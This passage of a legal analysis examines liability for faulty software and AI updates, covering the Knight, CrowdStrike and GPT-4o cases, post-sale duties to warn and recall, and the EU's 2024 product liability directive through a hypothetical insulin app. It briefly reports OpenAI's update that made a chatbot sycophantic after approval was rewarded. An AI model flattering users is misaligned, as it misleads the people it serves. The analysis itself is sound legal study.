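In the Knight, CrowdStrike and ChatGPT failures, the companies had tested a good deal but had not tested what the change affected. CrowdStrike never tested a specific value in the 21st field, Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving the mechanism that stopped it, and OpenAI rewarded approval without measuring sycophancy. A plaintiff can explain such a gap to a jury in one sentence and prove it more easily than a general claim that the company tested too little. If the maker of the insulin app changes how its estimates adapt to illness, it should test the new version on glucose records from patients who were ill.

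Failing to release an update in stages is a strong sign of carelessness if the fault would have appeared quickly, but a weaker one if the harm is gradual or pleasant to users. OpenAI tried its update on a small group of users first, and their approval gave it a reason to release the model more widely. A staged release therefore protects users only if the company checks for the relevant harms at each stage.

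How much an ignored warning counts against a company depends on how clear it was and who knew of it. Knight's emails named the faulty function, but nobody read them. OpenAI's testers were much vaguer, but the company considered their doubts and released the model anyway. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably prefer the OpenAI case, because knowingly accepting a risk is easier to present as blameworthy than failing to read emails. The danger is that companies will respond by asking testers for fewer opinions.

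Being able to undo an update also matters, but a company has to test its method. Knight's attempt to undo its update spread the fault to seven more servers. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes but could not remotely restore many of the computers that had already crashed. OpenAI had a previous version ready and restored it within about a day, which limited the harm. Rolling back a dose calculator cannot undo a dose that a patient has already injected. The law on duties after sale covers repairs that companies make by sending a further update.

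Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and similar rules in most states bar plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Lawmakers wanted companies to fix dangers without fear that the repair would be treated as an admission of fault. CrowdStrike's adoption of staged releases and OpenAI's new sycophancy tests would probably fall under such rules. Many courts do let jurors see an investigation into the causes of an accident. California also allows evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), which could help families suing OpenAI there.

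### Why so few cases reach a judgment

None of these disputes has produced a court judgment on how much care a company must take before sending an update. Knight and Apple settled, Delta's case has survived only an initial legal challenge, the Raines' claims remain unproved, and the April 2025 update has led to no ruling. The evidence of poor diligence therefore comes mostly from one regulator's uncontested findings and from companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Lawyers can cite these findings and accounts to argue what care requires, but they don't bind any judge.

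One reason is the economic loss rule. In most states, it prevents a customer from suing in negligence or strict liability for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, when nobody was hurt and no other property was damaged. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that contract law is better suited to settling who bears such a loss, because a commercial buyer can bargain for a warranty or buy insurance. Traders who got worse prices during Knight's 45 minutes would have faced the same obstacle if they had sued Knight in negligence.

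In its motion to dismiss Delta's suit, CrowdStrike relied on this rule and argued that Delta was trying to escape a contract that capped its damages, according to NBC Philadelphia. The judge let the gross negligence claim continue despite the rule, but the cap could still leave Delta with little if it wins. CrowdStrike's lawyer has said the cap would limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars, and $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Delta says it lost. Such a cap also weakens the seller's incentive to test. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, which helps explain why Delta alleges that instead of ordinary carelessness.

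Other people affected by the CrowdStrike outage had even less success. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers in June 2025 because federal airline deregulation law overrides state claims about airline services. Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that investors lost in January because they had not adequately alleged that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless. Neither court needed to decide whether CrowdStrike had tested its update properly.

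Suits over bodily injury avoid some of these obstacles. The economic loss rule doesn't apply to a death or an overdose, and American courts are much less willing to enforce a contract that limits a consumer's claim for physical injury. A patient harmed by the insulin app could therefore reach a jury more easily than Delta, even though Delta's financial loss was far larger. She would still have to prove causation and, for strict liability, that the app is a product. If her case were strong, the maker would have good reason to settle before a court set a standard for its later updates.

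Public authorities may be more willing to press for a ruling. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta, which settled in August. States suing under consumer protection laws often don't have to prove that a particular version of a product injured a particular person. But those laws mostly concern unfair or deceptive conduct, so a state could win without a court deciding how thoroughly OpenAI should have tested its models.

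## Duties to warn, repair and recall after sale

Delta sued CrowdStrike for sending a bad update. A patient hurt by the insulin app might complain instead that the maker learned of a fault and sent nothing. Her claim would rest on a post-sale duty to warn, repair, update or recall. Such a duty can cover harms that the time-of-sale rule leaves out, because it concerns what the maker did after the sale. American courts have accepted post-sale duties to warn much more readily than duties to repair.

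### Sections 10 and 11 of the Restatement

Under section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given the warning. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, sets out the four conditions under which a reasonable seller would do so:

1. It knows of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property, or would know if it took reasonable care.
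2. It can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. It can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, called post-sale warnings a "monster duty", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), and the Restatement's conditions were their attempt to limit it. Iowa's highest court later adopted those conditions. It also required judges to tell jurors about them, according to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, because a general instruction to consider what was reasonable gives jurors too little guidance on the burdens a maker faces after a sale. More than thirty states have adopted post-sale duties of some kind, but the details vary.

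The third condition is harder to meet for some AI systems than for others. A patient can act on a warning to check their dose with a doctor after a recent illness, but a chatbot user warned that the latest version is more likely to flatter them can do much less, because they may not recognise the flattery.

Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable only if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out a recall that a government directive specifically requires or that the seller has itself undertaken. Smith explains that the section includes voluntary recalls because a company shouldn't face a lesser obligation for acting just before a regulator would have forced it to. A company that knows of a danger but receives no order and starts no recall isn't liable under section 11, however cheap the repair, although it may be liable for failing to warn. When OpenAI restored the earlier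 version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it did something very like a recall. No court has decided whether section 11 covers withdrawing a model that runs on the company's own servers.

### Farm cultivators and metal presses

In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), a Kansas man stood under a raised wing of a 28-foot-wide cultivator that his father had bought in 1977. When he pulled out the pin that locked the wing, it fell on him. The court assumed that the manufacturer did not know of this danger in 1977 but knew by 1983 that the wings were causing accidents. That year its competitor John Deere began a compulsory programme to make similar machines safer. A vice-president of the manufacturer eventually heard of the programme and thought that not doing the same was an acceptable risk.

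The Supreme Court of Kansas recognised that a maker who can readily trace its buyers has a duty to warn them when it discovers a life-threatening hazard that was present at manufacture but unforeseeable at the time of sale. The duty arises in negligence, so the maker need only make reasonable efforts to warn. Those efforts might have been easy in this case, since the dealer kept a list of what its customers had bought and had repaired the machine at issue in 1987. But the court refused to impose a duty to retrofit or recall. Congress had given federal agencies power over recalls of cars, consumer goods and medical devices, and the court thought agencies and legislatures were better able to weigh the cost of finding and altering every machine.

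Two years later, in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), the Michigan Supreme Court heard the case of a worker who lost his thumb in a metal-bending press made in 1964. The trial judge had told jurors that a maker that learns of a design defect after the sale must take reasonable action to correct it, and the jury awarded $1 million. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It agreed with the Kansas court about agencies and gave two further reasons. Jurors who hear about later safety devices may judge the 1964 design by later standards, and a company that had to improve its old machines whenever it invented a safer one would have less reason to invent.

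These reasons are persuasive for heavy machinery, where a warning takes only a letter and a retrofit may require sending a mechanic to every farm. But a separate opinion in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* accepted that reasonable care may sometimes require more than a notice, and the majority refused the duty only "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". Two service calls and about thirty mailings in over twenty years were not enough. Most of the cases that had found such a relationship involved aircraft. In *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979), a manufacturer had decided to replace an old type of tail-rotor blade, and a Texas court held that it had to use reasonable means to complete the replacement.

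Both *Patton* and *Gregory* limited post-sale duties to hazards that existed at manufacture. This limit is a serious obstacle for someone injured by drift or learned behaviour, since the maker will say that the hazard came later. Section 10 has no such limit, which is one reason some courts have resisted it. In *DeSantis v. Frick* (1999), the plaintiff argued that even if a refrigeration system was not defective when sold in 1964, its maker should have warned of a safety part that became recommended decades later. In an opinion by Judge Lally-Green, a Pennsylvania appeals court declined to adopt section 10. By contrast, Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a seller discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product has left its control. If patients using the insulin app switch to a sensor that reads slightly high,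 their chance of winning a failure-to-warn claim could depend on the state they live in.

### The argument from connected products

Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated vehicles, argues that makers' growing contact with their products and customers should widen these duties. Crootof (2019), in *The Internet of Torts*, builds on his work in a study of household devices that companies can alter remotely. The argument has four steps:

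1. Courts limited post-sale duties because makers couldn't see how their products failed, find the people using them or repair them cheaply.
2. The maker of a connected product receives data about failures, has a way to reach each user and can send a repair to every copy at once.
3. The reasons for the limits therefore don't apply to such a maker.
4. Courts should accordingly expect it to warn more often and, where a warning is not enough, to send an update.

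The second step is true of the insulin app and most chatbots, though only sending a repair is cheap. Engineers still have to find the fault, correct it and test the result. The first step leaves out the Kansas and Michigan judges' other concerns, about confusing jurors and doing an agency's work, and a data connection resolves neither. Smith concedes that the concern about agencies remains. It is weaker for AI than for cars, because no American agency has recall powers over general-purpose chatbots comparable to those over vehicles and medical devices.

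Courts could accept this argument without overruling *Gregory* by applying the exception for a controlling relationship. A company that sends every patient a new model each month has far more control than one that repaired a press in 1967 and again in 1973. According to Crootof, even firm critics of a duty to update accept it when the danger is too great for a warning to protect people, the maker can locate the users, and the maker can regain control of the product. The app's maker plainly meets the last two conditions, and probably meets the first if patients can't tell a bad estimate from a good one and have to keep injecting insulin in the meantime. But American courts have been slow to move in this direction, and a general duty to update remains a proposal.

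A product's component suppliers may not have such a relationship with its users. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the supplier of a ventilator's motor had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire hazard. The supplier of the language model that counts carbohydrates for the insulin app could cite this decision, because it doesn't know who the patients are. But it knows the app's maker and could warn that one customer at almost no expense.

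### Objections to wider duties

Wider duties may punish companies that monitor their products, because what a maker learns about its failures can create a duty that a maker that never looks may escape. The phrase "reasonably should know" in section 10 is meant to prevent this, but the Restatement's official comments describe constant monitoring in the field as usually too burdensome. Smith suggests that courts could treat a deliberate decision not to find out as knowledge, as the US Supreme Court has done in patent law, while accepting that a company may have good reasons for not collecting data. The insulin app's maker would have little excuse for not finding out, because it already pools patients' readings every month for retraining and would only have to search them for dangerous lows. The objection is more serious for a developer that protects its users' privacy by not keeping their conversations.

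The cultivator's manufacturer also objected that if duties lasted as long as a machine did, companies would build machines that wore out quickly. A software company can go further and switch the product off. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a German study of monitoring duties, describes the Basis Peak, an Intel smartwatch that overheated and burned some of its wearers. In June 2016 Intel hoped to fix the watch with a software update. By August it had recalled the watch and announced that it would close the supporting online service at the end of the year. A standard of reasonable care doesn't require a company to support a product forever, but it doesn't specify when support may end. Announcing a support period at the time of sale would help, provided that an app that gives medical advice stops giving it when that period ends.

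Updates can also harm customers, as CrowdStrike's did. Crootof therefore proposes a matching duty to interfere with a device remotely only when doing so is reasonably safe. She cites lenders who disable borrowers' cars after missed payments, in some cases reportedly while the car was idling at an intersection. Switching off a dose calculator overnight could be similarly dangerous.

These invented figures show how this risk affects the choice between warning and repair. Suppose a fault in the app causes 10 harmful doses a day. A repair tested for one day has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a new fault, which would cause 500 harmful doses before the maker could withdraw the repair. After seven days of testing, the chance is 1 per cent. The table adds the harm expected while patients wait for the repair to the harm expected from a bad repair.

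| Expected harmful doses | Repair after one day | Repair after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 + 25 = 35 | 70 + 5 = 75 |
| Warning that prevents 80 per cent of the harm | 2 + 25 = 27 | 14 + 5 = 19 |

Courts have treated warning as a less burdensome duty than repair, but for software an early warning can also make the repair safer by giving the maker time to test it. A maker that has given users a good warning should take a week to test the repair, but one that has given no warning should send a hurried repair instead.

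### The German duty to monitor

German law places more weight on monitoring. According to Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, German lawyers have generally accepted since a 1981 Federal Court of Justice decision that manufacturers have an independent duty to monitor their products. This duty includes following scientific and technical developments in their field.

In 1986 the same court extended the duty to other companies' accessories. A motorcyclist had died after his Honda, fitted with a handlebar fairing from another manufacturer, became unstable at speed. The court held that a motorcycle maker must watch for such dangerous combinations and warn riders. A patient whose new glucose sensor reads high might rely on this decision, but Brenner opposes extending it to errors that one company's product passes to another company's product in an open system. The patient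 has a stronger argument if the app's maker approves particular sensors.

The court first considered a duty to recall on its merits in 2008, according to *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*. A public care-insurance fund had supplied people at home with beds whose design created a risk of fire and of trapping the occupant. The manufacturer refused to pay for alterations, so the fund paid for them and sued. According to DGUV (2009), the association of German public accident insurers, the manufacturer had to counter a danger to life and limb, especially one built into the design, but did not have to alter the beds itself. Once the fund had full information about the danger and how to remove it, social insurance law required it to make the beds safe, and the court could expect it to do so.

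The fund lost, as the injured man in Kansas did on his retrofit claim, but the German court's reasoning would help someone suing over software. The judges considered what effective protection required, rather than leaving recalls to regulators, and found that someone other than the maker was already bound to provide it. No insurer can repair the insulin app, because only the maker can change the model.

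According to Brenner, a warning may not be enough when users can't judge the danger or adapt to it, or when they are likely to ignore the warning and endanger other people. He finds no fixed end to the monitoring duty, although a duty to recall can weaken over time into a duty to warn. The EU's new product liability rules add liability for some missing updates.

### Recalls delivered as software

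American car makers already repair safety defects by sending updates over the air. Federal law requires them to notify owners of such defects and remedy them free of charge, and an update can serve as the remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It concluded that Tesla's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent an update that added alerts and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

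In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. By early May it had identified 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Those crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because drivers covered enormous distances in the updated cars. NHTSA's more telling concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. If Tesla undertook the recall, section 11 would require it to act reasonably in carrying it out, and an injured person could argue that an optional safeguard doesn't meet that standard when the danger is inattentive drivers.

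Waymo operates its driverless taxis itself, so it doesn't have to rely on owners to get them repaired. But it still couldn't assume that a repair had worked. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further incidents after Waymo had updated the cars. An operator like Waymo can at least keep its cars away from a dangerous situation until it has a repair that works, but a developer can't do the same with a model that customers run on their own computers.

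### Repairs as evidence

A repair can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. But the rule covers only measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. Plaintiffs can also use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible or that the defendant controlled the product, if the defendant disputes the point. If a maker denies that it controls its app, jurors may therefore hear about the updates it has sent.

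The timing of a repair matters more for software than for machinery because software is repaired so often. Suppose the insulin app causes one overdose in April, the maker repairs the fault on 1 May, and a second patient, whose phone failed to install the repair, has an overdose in June. Rule 407 stops the first patient from using the May repair to prove fault, but not the second, because the repair came before her injury. A company that repairs a fault quickly but reaches only 90 per cent of its users has therefore created evidence that the other 10 per cent can use if the fault later injures them.

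State rules can differ. A Kansas statute excludes evidence of improvements made after the sale, even if they came before the injury. In *Patton*, the manufacturer argued that the statute also excluded evidence of accidents it had learned about after the sale. The Supreme Court of Kansas rejected that reading because it would have protected a company that knew of a deadly hazard and did nothing. Several federal appeals courts decline to apply Rule 407 to changes that an authority has ordered, because a company needs no encouragement to make changes it is required to make. Tesla's recall, which the company made under pressure from a regulator it disagreed with, would be a borderline case.

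### What the maker needs at launch

A company needs to build the tools for these duties before the first injury. To notice that the insulin app is overdosing people who have just been ill, its maker needs a record of the model version and estimate behind each dose, linked to the glucose readings that followed. It needs a way to warn patients who have turned off notifications. It also needs to be able to stop the app from adapting while keeping the doctor's original figure in place, so that patients still get advice while engineers work on a repair. The maker should test all of this before launch, including reverting to an earlier version, since Knight Capital made its failure worse by trying to undo an update.

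A developer who left these tools out to avoid the duties could still be liable, since Smith suggests that the lack of remote updating may itself become a design defect. A patient could then cite the same app with a working update channel as the safer alternative. Because the channel was already missing on the day of sale, the time-of-sale rule would not bar her claim.

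## Manufacturer's control in the new EU product liability law

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer that can still send updates remains liable for most faults its software develops after launch, whether or not it was careless. This may soon make it much easier for patients injured in the European Union to claim compensation. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

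A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so the patient sues under national law. States can't give more or less protection than this directive does, except where it allows them to. Its rules are in its articles. The numbered recitals before them explain the rules and help courts interpret them, but aren't binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version the legislators approved, has 64 recitals, several of which concern AI.

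The law covers only damage suffered by individuals, so a company in Delta's position would get no compensation. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work.

### Which products a maker controls

Article 4(1) defines software as a product, which settles for Europe a question that American courts still dispute. Under recital 13, this includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them as an online service, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial.

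Article 4(5) defines manufacturer's control in two parts. The first covers a component, update or modification that the manufacturer supplies or makes itself, or that another company supplies or makes with its authorisation or consent. The second requires only the ability to supply software updates. The article doesn't state whether one part is enough, but recital 19 clearly supports that reading because it treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A company that can send updates is therefore in control even if it has never sent one.

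Under recital 18, a maker does not consent to another company's component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit them. The maker of the insulin app built its supplier's language model into the product, so it controls that component and is liable for its faults. The supplier can be liable as well. A glucose sensor that patients choose is probably outside the app maker's control. But article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with this one, so an app that doesn't work properly with a common sensor may itself be defective.

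The definition is harder to apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Once a customer runs its own copy, the developer usually can't update it, so the second part of the definition no longer applies. The first part might still apply, because it includes consent to "the modification of the product". Many licences for such models expressly permit fine-tuning, which goes further than failing to prohibit it. A court could read the licence as consent to any change the customer makes, but that would make the developer responsible for changes it never sees. The more natural reading is that consent must relate to a particular modification, or at least a particular kind. If the modification is substantial and outside the developer's control, article 8(2) treats whoever makes it and then supplies the result as a manufacturer.

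### How a court judges a product that learns

Under article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, and a court must consider all the circumstances. These now include the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after launch (article 7(2)(c)).

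Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect makers to design software and algorithms to prevent dangerous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The sensible reading is that a developer can't excuse a dangerous output by showing that nobody could have predicted it. The injured person must still prove a defect under article 10(1). Taken literally, the quoted words would make the developer liable for every injury that a learning system causes, but a recital can't override an article.

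This almost decides the case of the insulin app. No one expects a dose calculator to advise far too much insulin because the patient recently had flu. A chatbot that gives one bad answer in a million is a harder case, since the public may not expect perfection from it.

*Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) describes two of the more precise tests that scholars have proposed. Atienza Navarro would ask whether the ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same task. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro would ask whether the maker could have avoided or softened the behaviour through a reasonable alternative. The comparison with a human may excuse too much. An app that is on average more accurate than most patients' own arithmetic would pass, even if a simple limit on its estimate would have prevented this overdose. The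 app would fail the second test, but that test brings back much of the American argument about alternative designs, which article 7 doesn't require.

EU law treats timing differently from the American time-of-sale rule. Under Article 7(2)(e), the court looks to the moment of launch or, if the maker kept control, the moment that control ended. Izquierdo Grau concludes that the court must judge such a product as it was when it left the maker's control. But the insulin app is still under its maker's control when the overdose happens, so there is no such moment to examine. A court would presumably look at the version and estimate that produced the dose. Judges have room to do this because the article lists timing as one circumstance among several.

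A maker could avoid liability for defects that arise later by giving up its ability to send updates, but a court could still examine the app as it was on the day control ended. Leaving the app unsupervised while its estimates continue to adapt looks like a defect in itself, unless the maker first switches the learning off.

Under article 7(3), a product isn't defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, already exists or comes later. Suppose the app's maker releases a version in May with a limit on the estimate. A patient injured in April can't win by pointing to the May version alone, but the directive doesn't stop her from using it as evidence that a safer design was possible. An American court applying Rule 407 might keep that evidence from the jury. Under article 7(2)(g), a European court must also take any recall into account, although a recall doesn't create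 a presumption of defect.

### Getting the evidence

The patient has no access to the app's code or test results. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The maker may have to compile new documents from the information it holds, and the court can tell it to present them in a form people can understand.

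Even with the documents, she may not be able to prove a defect. Under article 10, a court will presume one in three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes a product that lacks the means of keeping logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

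Once she has established a defect, the court will presume that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect. An overdose is a typical result of an estimate that is too low.

Article 10(4) matters most for AI. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of complexity and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Courts in many member states normally require a high degree of probability, so "likely" is an easier standard for claimants to meet.

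The presumptions are all rebuttable, but companies still dislike them. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for guidance on article 10. Participants at a roundtable in March 2026 warned that differing national rules could increase litigation. The wording does leave room for differences, since the directive defines neither "excessive" nor "likely", and judges in 27 countries will have to interpret both words.

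### Faults that arise after launch

Article 11(1)(c) keeps a version of the old defence. A maker escapes liability by proving that the defect probably either did not exist at launch or arose later. Article 11(2) removes most of this defence for software. A maker cannot use it if the defect is due to any of the following within the maker's control: a related service (a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions), software (including its updates), a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification.

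| What makes the insulin app unsafe after launch | Can its maker use the later-defect defence? |
|---|---|
| A monthly version worsens doses for young children | No, because the maker supplied the update |
| The app learns a bad estimate from one patient's flu | No, because the maker controls the software that learns |
| The supplier replaces the model that counts carbohydrates | No, if the maker authorised or consented to the supplier's updates |
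| Patients switch to a sensor that reads slightly high | Probably not, if the app needed an update to stay safe |
| A stranger alters the app and sells the altered copy | Probably, unless the maker agreed to the alteration |

The second row rests partly on recital 50, in which the European Parliament and Council mention updates and "machine-learning algorithms" as causes for which makers remain liable. The biggest difference from American law is that it no longer matters when the defect began, although the patient must still show that there was one.

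The fourth row is less certain. Article 11(2)(c) refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which naturally includes an update that adjusts the app to a new sensor. A maker could argue that the rule covers only security updates, because recital 51 discusses missing updates almost entirely in terms of security vulnerabilities, but the article's wider wording should prevail. The same recital states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. This is consistent with the article, because no authority can use the directive to order the maker to repair the app, but the maker must pay if the lack of a repair makes the app defective and someone is hurt.

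Under recital 51, a maker that sends a repair isn't liable if the patient's phone doesn't install it for reasons beyond the maker's control, for example because the owner ignores the update. But the patient can also base her claim on the faulty software the maker supplied before the repair. A court could then reduce her compensation under article 13(2) if she was negligent in not installing the repair, though a patient whose phone silently failed to download it was hardly negligent.

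### Defects that nobody could discover

A maker can still defend itself under article 11(1)(e) by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The 1985 directive also had one, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) in 1997.

The United Kingdom had written the defence into its own law by referring to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission sued, arguing that this turned an objective test into one about reasonable producers. The Court agreed that the test was objective and depended on the most advanced knowledge at the time, not on industry practice or what the producer happened to know. But it added that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted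 research in an international English-language journal with a study by an academic in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal. The Commission still lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply their law wrongly.

AI research usually appears online before it reaches any journal, so almost all published findings are accessible. A developer therefore could not claim that it had missed the work of Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment, though it might fairly claim ignorance of a result that a rival laboratory kept secret. It also could not argue that a test was too expensive to be reasonable, because the directive's standard is whether anyone could discover the defect, with no exception for cost.

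Only what was known at launch used to count against the maker, but article 11(1)(e) of the new directive also refers to the period when the product is under the maker's control. Suppose the insulin app reaches the market in January 2027, and in June 2028 researchers publish evidence that learning rules like its own overreact to a common medicine. That September, a patient taking the medicine suffers an overdose. Under the old rule, the maker could rely on what scientists knew in January 2027. Now it has to answer for the June 2028 findings, since it could have updated the app. If the overdose had happened in March 2028, the defence ought to succeed. The article doesn't state that the period stops at the injury, but using later discoveries against the maker would be the kind of hindsight that *Beshada* allowed in New Jersey.

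The defence may also fail where a maker knows of a type of defect but can't find it in a particular copy. An English court took that view of the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood was infected but could not yet test for it. The judge held that the defence covers unknown risks, but not known risks that the supplier can't detect in a particular product. The decision doesn't bind EU courts. If they follow it, developers will rarely be able to use the defence for types of failure already known from the fine-tuning experiments, even when individual instances are unpredictable.

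Some countries may not allow the defence at all. Article 18 lets states keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the 1985 directive. States can also introduce new exclusions for specific product categories if these are proportionate and serve a public interest, but they must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A country could, for example, try to exclude the defence for medical software that learns.

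### What diligence is worth without fault

Under the directive, careful testing is no defence to a claim. The invented figures for the insulin app's 20 yearly updates nevertheless suggest that testing matters no less in Europe than in the United States. Without testing, those updates cause an expected $4 million of harm. The shared test system costs $700,000 and reduces the expected harm to $1.2 million. A maker that pays for all the harm therefore spends $1.9 million with the system and $4 million without it. It has the same reason to buy the system as a maker under a perfectly applied negligence rule, and no court needs to estimate the value of the test.

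Under negligence, patients bear the remaining $1.2 million of harm if the maker was careful, while under strict liability the maker pays it. Strict liability therefore also gives the maker a reason to release fewer updates. Each tested update still causes an average of $60,000 of harm and costs $20,000 to test, so the maker would lose money by releasing a minor improvement worth $50,000 to it. These calculations assume that every injured patient claims and wins, which certainly won't happen. Where patients don't notice that an update hurt them, the maker saves money by testing less.

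Diligence also produces evidence. If the app's maker recorded the version and estimate used for each dose, it could rerun the calculation and perhaps show that the advice was sound and that the patient injected more than the app recommended. Without those records, it would have trouble rebutting a presumption of defect. Records of literature searches and tests would support the development risk defence but can't establish it alone, because the defence depends on what was known anywhere in the world, not just within the company. After paying the patient, the maker could also use its records to recover money from the supplier of a faulty component, unless the component was software, the supplier was a small enterprise when the component reached the market, and the maker had agreed to waive its right to recover.

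The same files can help the patient. An internal message warning that estimates fall too quickly after an illness would make a defect much easier to prove, and article 9 gives her a way to obtain it. A company might therefore decide to keep fewer records. That is a poor strategy where the law requires logs, since a missing log supports a presumption of defect. It is risky elsewhere, because the maker will have no records to answer with if a judge finds a defect likely. But companies may still be tempted to record less and run fewer tests, because the directive requires them to disclose only the evidence they have.

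Article 2(4) preserves other claims in which fault matters. A person can still sue under national negligence law, including for losses that the directive excludes, and the quality of the testing will be central to that claim.

### Does continuous learning mean generative AI?

Izquierdo Grau argues that the reference to continued learning in article 7(2)(c) should apply to generative AI. He divides AI into systems that keep learning from their surroundings after launch, which he calls generative, and systems that don't, which he regards as close to ordinary pre-programmed software. His main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this division, is that the manufacturer's control is decisive, because a company that can correct the data, the algorithm and the new functions can fairly be held responsible for what goes wrong with them. He identifies three ways learning can go wrong: the system learns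 from inaccurate or outdated data, the algorithm chooses badly (as when a navigation system asked for the fastest route ignores traffic), or the product performs a newly learned function badly.

The control argument is convincing, but Izquierdo Grau's division is not. "Generative" ordinarily describes models that produce content such as text or images, and most generative models are locked between releases. The insulin app's estimate of a patient's response changes every week, but it is a single number and so not generative in this sense. As most readers would understand the division, it would wrongly count a locked chatbot as a continuous learner and exclude the dose calculator.

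If Izquierdo Grau answers this objection by saying that he defined generative AI by its learning, his claim becomes true by definition and doesn't help a court decide which products it covers. The article refers to "any ability" to learn *or* acquire new features and doesn't mention the technology. That wording covers the dose calculator. It probably also covers a chatbot that stores memories around a locked model, because the chatbot acquires something new without changing the model's weights. For a product still within its maker's control, the label matters less than Izquierdo Grau's emphasis suggests, since article 11(2) removes the later-defect defence for all software.

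### A chatbot that gives bad advice

Suppose a woman with a fever asks a chatbot what to take, follows its answer and damages her liver. Izquierdo Grau, using a similar example, rightly points out that the maker of her phone or computer would not be liable. He also doubts that the directive applies to chatbots offered as a service when no other product depends on them for its safety. But recital 13 covers software supplied as a service, so the obvious defendant is the chatbot's developer.

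His other, more serious objection is that Recital 13 also states that information is not a product. In 2021, in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

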